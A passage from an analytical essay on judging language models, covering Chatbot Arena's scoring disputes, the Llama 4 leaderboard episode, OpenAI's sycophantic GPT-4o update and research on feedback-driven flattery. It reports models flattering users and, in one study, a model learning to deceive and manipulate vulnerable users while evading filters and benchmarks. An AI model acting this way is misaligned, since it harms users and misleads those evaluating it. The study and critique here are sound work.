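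In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) turn the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. The site shows evenly matched models together more often, because it takes more votes to tell which model is better. To stop these pairs from dominating the scores, they weight each vote by the inverse of the probability of showing that pair. If one pair appears four times as often as another, each of its votes counts a quarter as much.

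Scores based on votes are uncertain, so Arena now publishes a range of possible ranks next to each model's rank. For example, if two models have confidence intervals entirely above model M's, and five others have intervals that overlap M's, then M's range is 3rd to 8th.

### Agreement with experts

By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. To check the quality of the votes, Chiang and colleagues took 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and each of two weaker models and had graduate students at Berkeley judge them again. These experts did not know which model had written which answer. They checked facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each battle.

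| GPT-4-Turbo's opponent | Voters agreed with expert 1 | Voters agreed with expert 2 | The experts agreed with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 72.8% | 77.8% | 89.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 73.8% | 83.1% | 79.4% |

Chiang and colleagues conclude that the votes are of decent quality. They attribute most of the gap between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

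The percentages overstate how well the voters matched the experts, because GPT-4-Turbo won most of the battles whoever judged them. Against Llama-2-13B, voters preferred it 81.2% of the time and expert 1 preferred it 89.4% of the time. If every judgement named a winner, two people choosing at random at those rates would agree on 0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106 ≈ 75% of battles. The voters and expert 1 agreed on slightly fewer, which gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about −0.07. The other three comparisons between voters and experts give kappas of about 0.18, 0.20 and 0.42. The two experts' kappas with each other are about 0.51 and 0.16.

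A single vote is therefore weak evidence of which answer an expert would prefer. The totals are more reassuring, since voters and experts all placed GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of both opponents. But the gaps were so large that these results cannot establish whether voters would correctly rank two closely matched models.

Voters have one advantage over the experts because they wrote the prompt and know what they wanted. But they are an unusual group. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers, and acknowledged that the votes measure helpfulness and not safety. Surge AI, which has a commercial interest because it sells human evaluation, disagreed with 52% of the 500 votes it reviewed. *Style Over Substance* (2025) reports that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or contained grammatical errors.

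### The Llama 4 episode

In April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models, including Maverick. A version called "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" had reached second place on the site, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who tried the public version soon noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the experimental version's answers in the battles.

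The operators then published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. The operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and that Meta's interpretation of their policy "did not match what we expect from model providers" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025).

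Meta called the model experimental and, according to AiNews, said that it was "optimized for conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions. However, Meta did not mention that the result did not apply to the model people could download.

When the operators tested the released version, it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Meta's tuning had evidently won many votes. But the two versions may have differed in more than style, so emojis and formatting may not explain the whole fall in rank.

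The operators apologised and rewrote their policy. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a developer who wants an early score for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that the public will get the identical model. If the released model differs, Arena removes it from the ranking until the model can be tested again. A developer may still tune a model to win votes, provided it releases the tuned version.

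### Private testing and lucky scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) criticised the site more broadly in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which had its own models in the ranking, and they disclosed this. They combined records of about 2 million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that developers could test several unreleased variants of a model under codenames, see the scores privately and release only the best. It counted 27 such variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before Llama 4 came out, and 10 from Google in the same period. Meta had another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that interpret images. The paper found none from academic laboratories.

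Publishing only the best score overstates quality even if all the variants are equally good. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants, each with a true score of 1,400. Against opponents of similar strength, a score based on n votes has a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points, or about 6 points for 3,000 votes. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.0 standard deviations above the mean, so the developer would publish a score of about 1,413.

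| Variants tested | Average overstatement, 1,000 votes each | Average overstatement, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 25 | 14 |

If the chosen variant then collects another 3,000 votes, the overstatement of 13 points falls by half.

A 13-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 52%, but it can raise a model several places where scores are close. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering one of Cohere's models, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The identical copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them.

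Real variants usually differ in quality, so selecting the top scorer can find a better variant as well as a lucky one. Suppose the true scores of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. With 3,000 votes each, the winner would score about 42 points above the average variant, of which about 38 would be real and 4 would be luck. Singh and colleagues also entered two different variants of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

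In that case, private testing mainly helps a developer find the variant that voters actually prefer. This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and its value to users depends on why voters prefer the winner. Users get a better model if the variants differ in accuracy and voters can recognise the difference, but if the variants differ in length and cheerfulness, the winner may just be longer and more cheerful, like the experimental Maverick.

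### Unequal access to prompts and votes

Developers also collect data from the battles. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the site's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Developers get more data when they test more variants and when their models appear more often. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. A company that runs its own model for the site sees every prompt the model receives, but developers whose models run on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data.

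Old prompts help to predict new ones. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

To estimate how much such data help, they fine-tuned three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from Arena. They then compared each version's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge.

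| Training data from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the score on MMLU, a test of knowledge, stayed almost flat. Singh and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had been fitted to one test. MMLU is a poor check on this, because a model can get better at answering users' requests without learning more facts. Comparing the three versions on users' prompts from another source would have been more informative.

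Singh and colleagues also criticised how the site retires models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site officially listed only 47 as retired. This matters because the prompts change. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A model that is good at Russian but left the site before most of that increase keeps a score that gives little weight to its Russian.

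### The operators' reply

In a published response, Arena accepted some recommendations, such as marking retired models clearly, but disputed six claims.

| Claim | Reply |
|---|---|
| Private testing can raise a score by 100 points or more | The simulation assumed an arbitrary spread of scores. The real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and it disappears as new votes arrive |
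| Identical models can get substantially different scores | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Large companies get preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many variants as the site can handle, and large companies build more models. Cohere had tested nine in 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | The site published it in March 2024 |
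| Open-source models make up only 8.8% of the site | The figure is 40.9% with open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma |
| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | The test used 500 fixed prompts and a model as judge, with no human votes |

Arena is largely right about the size of the gain from luck. Its figure of 11 points is close to the 14 in the earlier calculation and far below 100. *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points for 10 variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the operators add that the simulation mixed luck with real differences between variants, and that helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. However, they assume at least 3,000 votes per variant, while the current policy allows a score after 1,000.

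The reply about identical models is also correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because the 17-point gap between the two copies was ordinary noise, and a developer who can choose which score to publish benefits from that noise.

The two sides give similar figures for open models. Singh and colleagues report 29.7% for open-weight models and 8.9% for fully open-source ones, a total of 38.6%, while Arena reports 40.9%.

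The dispute over secrecy is partly about wording. Arena had published a policy on testing unreleased models, but promised to state explicitly in a future version that every developer could test several variants. A developer who read the old policy might not have realised this, and Cohere's researchers say they learned of it only by asking.

Arena's objection to the training experiment is fair as well. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its results correlate at 98.6% with the site's ranking, but a correlation across ordinary models may not hold for a model trained on the site's prompts. The experiment makes it likely that training on Arena data helps a model win votes, but it doesn't show by how much.

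### Adjusting for style

The operators had known since at least 2024 that presentation affects votes. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research organisation that then ran the site explained how it adjusts for this. It adds terms for the style of the two answers to the Bradley–Terry model:

log-odds that A wins = r_A − r_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Here each z measures how much A's answer differs from B's in one feature, and each γ is a weight that the regression estimates from the votes. For length, z is based on

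(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B).

Dividing by the sum of the two lengths makes the difference relative, so answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. LMSYS treated the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases the same way, then put all four features on a common scale.

The estimated weights were 0.249 for length, 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. An answer one unit longer on the common scale would win about 56% of otherwise even battles. The regression attributes this advantage to length, so it no longer raises the rating of the model that wrote the longer answers.

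| Model | Rank before adjustment | Rank after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |

The adjustment can also remove credit that a model deserves. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning, which may make it both longer and better. Longer answers tend to win, but the regression cannot show how much of that advantage comes from length itself. LMSYS proposed randomised trials to measure this.

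More fundamentally, the regression corrects only for features someone has thought to measure. The four features used in 2024 did not include emojis or tone. When Arena later added both, using a language model to classify tone, Grok-3 and the experimental Maverick fell in the ranking and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers had beaten neutral ones 64% of the time. An assertive tone that hides errors would likewise keep raising a model's score until someone added a measure of it.

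Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records two more discoveries of this kind. In March 2026 the site began turning 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier answers. Arena added a term to the regression for each bias. It had also found that style affects votes differently when models search the web, and in August 2025 it stopped adjusting the search ranking for style by default while it studied the difference.

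### Manipulated votes

Because anyone can vote, someone with a stake in the ranking could try to identify a particular model's answers and vote for them regardless of quality. Automated accounts could cast many such votes.

Arena filters votes before calculating scores. It discards conversations in which users try to make a model reveal its identity, which account for less than 4% of votes. It also limits how often the same prompt can count, which removes about 10%. Since September 2025 it has excluded users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

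Chiang and colleagues had tested an early method for finding such users, which compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 ordinary ones. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the anomalous users and one of the ordinary ones. The 12 it missed behaved normally some of the time, as a careful manipulator would. Arena's filters have changed since then, but one cannot infer how many manipulated votes remain from the number the filters remove.

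### Arena in late 2026

The research project has become a large business. Arena raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion and says it has tens of millions of visitors a month, according to the Chinese news report *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Its revenue comes from a paid evaluation service launched in September 2025. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this revenue reached $100 million a year by June. The customers include developers whose models Arena ranks, which is a conflict of interest, although the service would lose much of its value if people stopped trusting the ranking.

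Singh and colleagues recommended that the site publish the score of every private variant and limit how many a developer can test, for example to three at once. Arena has done neither, and developers can still test several variants, see the results privately and withdraw them. But if Arena tested a model anonymously before its release, it now labels the score "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive. This addresses scores that were high by chance, though developers can still choose the variant whose style voters like best.

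Arena has also begun to measure things that voters may miss. Its *Product Changelog* lists a ranking from July 2026 that accounts for factual accuracy, and an Alignment Index from October. The index records how often models in real agent sessions take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely report that they have finished a task.

Another addition from July, AutoEvals, ranks a new model on the day of its release, before the public has voted. The scores come from reward models that Arena trained on past votes, including more than 3 million comparisons for images alone. This is much faster than waiting for thousands of people to vote, but the reward models will also learn the voters' preference for long, cheerful answers. If a developer learns to exploit the reward models' own errors, filters against manipulated votes offer no protection, because the developer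 doesn't need anyone to vote.

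## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: training on users' approval

ChatGPT's users rate its answers with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Unlike visitors to Chatbot Arena, who compare anonymous answers, they are rating an assistant they rely on for their own questions. In April 2025 OpenAI used these ratings to help train an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The updated model flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days and published two accounts of what had gone wrong.

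### What changed in training

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains GPT-4o by reinforcement learning with several weighted rewards, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The April update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

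An invented example shows how a minor reward can change what training favours. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. The main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.7, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.8. If the thumbs reward has 10% of the total weight, the honest answer scores higher, at 0.76 to 0.71. At 30%, the flattering answer scores higher, at 0.73 to 0.68. The two answers score equally at 20%, and any more weight on the thumbs reward favours flattery. A weight this small is enough because the main reward gives the two answers similar scores.

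OpenAI's first and shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the *New York Times* investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They report that OpenAI's teams blamed the weight given to exchanges that users liked. Neither of OpenAI's accounts describes retraining the model without the thumbs reward, so they do not establish how much of the change that reward caused.

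### Good numbers and uneasy testers

OpenAI had checked the update in several ways before releasing it. One was an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of other users.

| Check | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly direct harm by malicious users | Among the best of the candidate versions |
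| A/B test | Thumbs, side-by-side choices and usage | Users preferred it and were more likely to return daily |
| Expert testers | How the model felt to use | "Slightly" off |

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report the A/B result and the comparison of candidates. They also report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too likely to prolong conversations and to validate users in exaggerated language. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team had opened a chat channel to discuss it. Both statements could be true if the formal test results left out that discussion.

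OpenAI released the update because users who tried it in an A/B test had liked it, and later called that decision "the wrong call". The test was a weaker check than it seemed, because it measured users' approval, which the training had also rewarded. A new group of users can reveal that a version scored well by luck, but they will probably enjoy flattery as much as the previous group did. The offline evaluations did not depend on users' approval, but none of those required for release tracked sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022.

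The testers therefore had the best evidence about this fault, though that does not mean their impressions should always outweigh the numbers. A record of how often their earlier objections had proved right would strengthen the case for letting them block a release. But even a vague objection can justify a delay, since it suggests what to measure next.

### Three days in public

The update reached all users on 25 April. People complained almost at once that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it answered that the idea "has potential". Other replies were more dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

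By Sunday OpenAI had decided the behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

Two explanations could plausibly reconcile the complaints with the A/B test. Flattery may please people at first but irritate them when it recurs in every answer. Or the people who complained may have been unusual, and the average user may have liked the update throughout. In its first account, OpenAI said it had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time, which favours the first explanation.

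The late-March version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of these people went to hospital and three died. The withdrawn update was available too briefly to explain most of these cases, and the cases alone cannot show how many of the crises ChatGPT caused.

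### Why human feedback can reward agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues had found evidence of this problem two years earlier. For *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), they analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public collection in which crowd workers had chosen the more helpful answer. They used GPT-4 to compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and a regression to estimate how each feature affected the workers' choices. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors. But no feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the workers also favoured truthful answers.

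In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a sycophantic answer, which agreed with the user, with a bare correction and with a correction that explained the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers also tended to choose the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

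These figures apply to unusually persuasive sycophancy, because the researchers had used another reward model to select each sycophantic answer from 4,096 attempts. The bare corrections gave no reasons, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers.

Optimising against Claude 2's reward model had mixed effects on sycophancy. Best-of-n selection made answers less likely to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem, but reinforcement learning made them more likely to do so. The model was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so human preferences cannot be the only cause.

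### Manipulating the users who reward it

Users also differ in what they approve of. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what a model learns when some users reward harmful answers. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B, a small model already trained to be safe, and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. They trained the model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, then had the updated model talk to more simulated users and repeated the cycle.

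| Situation | What simulated users rewarded | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking with a faulty tool | Not hearing about the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | Advice that led to a pleasant first experience | Leave out the risks |
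| Political questions | Agreement | Endorse even extreme views |

In the therapy-style chats, Williams and colleagues then reduced the users who rewarded harmful answers to 2% of the total. The model learned to recognise these users and encouraged their harmful wishes, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

Suppose that 2% of users are susceptible, and that harmful encouragement scores 1 point more than sound advice with them and 1 point less with everyone else. Encouraging everyone changes the average reward by 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96, while encouraging only the susceptible users raises it by 0.02. Training therefore confines the harmful behaviour to those users without removing it. A developer who read 100 random conversations would find only about two examples.

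Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to reveal the problem. With 2% of users susceptible, the trained model scored no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples to the training data improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations stopped the lies about bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk users out of travelling, which is harder to detect.

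No real people took part, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected trouble, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often it does. The model's background information described susceptible users as gullible or dependent, although the researchers report that it could learn to target them without this description. A real assistant would have to infer such traits from conversations and stored memories.

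A small vulnerable minority can still include many people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these signs, or that these users would reward harmful answers.

### What flattery does to users' judgement

Sycophantic advice can also change the judgement users bring to their ratings. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 models endorsed what people had done. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. In one example from the study, quoted by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top-voted human reply said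 that visitors should take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a 2025 preprint with the same title by Cheng, Lee and colleagues. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the sycophantic version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 0.46 points higher for quality and were more willing to use it again.

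Another 1,605 people imagined themselves in a conflict, read a single reply and wrote to the other person. Only 50% apologised or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75% after a critical one. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not weaken its influence.

These experiments had no neutral condition, so they cannot separate the effect of flattery from that of criticism. They also do not show that people prefer flattery to tactful honesty. In the live conversations, nobody established who had been right in the original conflict, so some participants may have had good reason to feel justified. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because Reddit users had judged the person to be in the wrong, and sycophantic replies affected participants' judgement even more in those cases.

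### How a user's approval differs from a paid rating

A developer can tell paid raters to put accuracy before friendliness and give them sources for checking answers. ChatGPT users get no instructions, and their thumbs-up may mean that an answer was correct, kind or just fast. Users often ask because they do not know the answer, so they have nothing to check it against, a problem that was also central to the reanalysis of Wen and colleagues' experiment. They also have a personal stake, because an honest answer may be critical of their work or marriage.

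The model also has more information about users than about paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that it usually has no information about the rater who will judge its answer, so it can exploit only weaknesses that are common among raters. But a conversation with a user can reveal that person's individual weaknesses.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) compared three collections of human choices. In Chatbot Arena's data, users judged answers to their own prompts. In HH-RLHF, crowd workers judged answers as if they had written the requests themselves. In Community Alignment, annotators in five countries compared answers for a project designed to study differences in values. The researchers used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user. They then subtracted the share of pairs in which people preferred the less agreeable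 answer from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one.

| Choices made by | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| HH-RLHF crowd workers | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Community Alignment annotators | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

The preference for agreement was modest overall and often strongest where the user was right. The large gap on invalid moral claims fits the idea that people want support when their own conduct is in question. But the collections also differ in their prompts and answers, so personal stake may explain only part of the gap.

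Raters with no personal stake in an answer can still prefer sycophantic ones. Sharma and colleagues' crowd workers were judging other people's misconceptions, and some still chose the false answer because they could not look anything up. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people who only imagined a conflict preferred the sycophantic replies about as strongly as people who discussed their own. Clear instructions and a way to check facts may therefore matter as much as having no stake in the answer.

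Automated judges can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude write scoring criteria for 20 desirable values, and its criteria for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". For each value, they trained one small model on these criteria and another on criteria for the opposite value. In all 20 pairs, the model trained for the desirable value showed more inappropriate agreement, by about 3 percentage points on average. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect. Randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

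### The case for satisfying users

Users' satisfaction is still a legitimate aim. Users often know better than a hired rater whether an answer solved their problem. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Its spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company watches whether people return because returning shows ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to". Some people also value warmth for its own sake. When the less flattering GPT-5 became the default in August 2025, some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI later let customers choose a friendlier personality.

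This defence works well for tone, where the goal is to match the user's preference. It works less well when users want a result they cannot yet see. Someone who asks whether a business plan is sound wants to avoid losing money, and may approve of bad advice until the business fails. The shoppers in Liang and colleagues' experiment also approved of bad advice until they learned how their purchases had turned out. Users' ratings also leave out other people the advice affects, such as the other party to a quarrel.

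After the incident OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Measuring this by return rates would not have revealed the problem in April, because users returned more often to the version that OpenAI later withdrew. Asking people weeks later whether the advice had helped would be a better measure, though it would be slow and many would not reply.

Commercial pressure also favours models that users return to more often. In October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. A memo linked to that message set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

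### Testing for sycophancy since the incident

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy to its pre-release tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B results were good. In its safety report on GPT-5, OpenAI stated that early measurements on real conversations found 69% less sycophancy than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less for paying users. In October 2025 OpenAI added a test for emotional reliance on the chatbot. GPT-4o remained available in ChatGPT until February 2026, when it was still the OpenAI model that scored highest for sycophancy, according to *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026).

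Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models from several companies, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Opus, which newer models have since replaced. They wrote 3,298 messages meant to get a model to agree with a doubtful claim, and measured how often it agreed when it should have objected. The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of someone else made little difference, so the models seem to have adapted to the particular user. OpenAI had also seen ChatGPT's memory make sycophancy worse in some cases.

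The researchers designed these messages to provoke sycophancy, so the rates do not show how often it occurs in everyday use. The lowest rates suggest that developers can largely prevent this kind of agreement. But none of the messages makes a straightforwardly valid claim, so a model that disagreed with everything would also score close to zero. Training against this test alone could therefore make a model contradict users needlessly.

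## Using several measures at once

A model that disagrees with everything can pass a test for sycophancy, but it would fail a second test of true claims. The usual advice is therefore to use more than one measure. Extra measures can capture a quality that a single score misses. They can also make a score harder to exploit, as long as a text that gets an undeserved high score on one measure does not also get one on the rest.

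### Creativity and enjoyment

In *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment*, Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026) tested whether readers enjoy the stories they find creative. They had Gemini 3.0 Pro write 12 stories of about 400 words each on three topics (such as a heist) in four tones. They chose a surreal tone to strengthen novelty, a melancholic one for emotional resonance, a witty one for craft (which they call value) and a clinical one for adherence to the instructions.

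Each of 115 native English speakers read one story, so each story had 8 to 11 readers. Participants rated their story from 1 to 7 for creativity and enjoyment, answered 11 questions about its components, such as whether the plot felt fresh, and then rated its creativity again. Sathya and colleagues grouped the 11 answers into four components and used regressions to predict the first creativity rating and the enjoyment rating. The coefficients show how strongly each component was associated with a rating, with the other three held constant.

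| Component | What it covers | Creativity | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | Fresh wording, unusual plot, surprise | 0.31 | −0.03 |
| Resonance | Emotional impact, empathy, food for thought | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Value | Engagement, style, logic | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| Adherence | Keeping to the topic and tone | −0.09 | 0.15 |

Novelty was associated with higher creativity ratings but had almost no relation to enjoyment. Resonance had the strongest association with both, so the researchers' summary that creativity judgements rely mainly on novelty does not fit readers' first impressions. It fits their second creativity ratings somewhat better. *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity* (2026), a companion paper by the same team, reports that novelty counted for more than resonance in those ratings, but less than value.

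Empathy with the characters was the strongest of the 11 predictors of enjoyment but had almost no weight for creativity. Whether a story stirred a specific emotion, such as sadness or fear, predicted creativity much better than enjoyment. These finer-grained results are uncertain, because 115 readers are few for a regression on 11 related questions. *Creativity Is Not Enjoyment* reports the weight of fresh vocabulary for enjoyment as +0.09 in one place and −0.11 in another.

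Sathya and colleagues also write that optimising for novelty can reduce enjoyment, and that raising the temperature, a setting that makes a generator's word choices more random, did so in their experiments. But they generated all 12 stories with default settings, and the coefficient of −0.03 for novelty is too small to suggest that novelty itself reduces enjoyment. A more likely danger is that optimising a generator for novelty could make its stories worse in other ways. The surreal stories averaged 5.29 for novelty, against 4.59 for the melancholic ones, but scored lower for resonance (4.16 against 5.03) and value (4.34 against 5.15), the two components most closely tied to enjoyment.

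Creativity and enjoyment ratings mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.76. When Sathya and colleagues divided readers into high and low on each rating, 95 of the 115 were high on both or low on both, 16 were high only on creativity, and 4 were high only on enjoyment. The difference between the last two groups follows from the cut-offs, which put 64 readers in the high group for creativity and only 52 for enjoyment, though the researchers treat it as a finding.

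A combined score would have hidden the 20 readers whose ratings diverged. A story rated 7 for creativity and 3 for enjoyment averages 5, and so does a story rated 5 for both. A developer who saw only the average would not know whether to make the next story more creative or more enjoyable.

Averaging over readers can also hide disagreement. In the companion paper, readers largely agreed on stories with high average creativity ratings but were divided over stories in the middle of the scale (the correlation between a story's average and the spread of its ratings was −0.71). This is partly arithmetic, because a story can average 6 out of 7 only if hardly anyone gives it a low mark. Still, the spread takes no extra effort to report, and it distinguishes a story that everyone finds passable from one that some readers admire and others dislike.

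### Independent and shared errors

Whether extra measures also make optimisation safer depends on how far their errors coincide. In the earlier example, a text's score was its quality plus a random error with the same variance, and the best-scoring of 100 texts had a quality of about 1.8. Suppose an evaluator now averages k such measures, and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the average's error is

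ρ + (1 − ρ)/k,

and the quality of the best-scoring text is about 2.51 / √(1 + that variance).

| Correlation between errors | 1 measure | 2 measures | 5 measures | Unlimited measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.77 | 2.05 | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 | 1.90 | 1.98 | 2.05 |
| 1 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

If the measures have independent errors, adding a second one raises the winning text's quality from 1.77 to 2.05, and using enough of them would identify the best text. If they share all their errors, adding more doesn't help. When errors are partly shared, extra measures soon stop helping. With an error correlation of 0.5, for example, an unlimited number of measures does only as well as two with independent errors.

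A rough measure with independent errors can therefore help more than a precise one that repeats existing errors. Adding a measure whose error is independent of the first measure's but has twice the variance, and giving it half the weight, raises the winner's quality to 1.94. Adding one as precise as the first, but with an error correlation of 0.8, raises it only to 1.82.

### Ensembles of reward models

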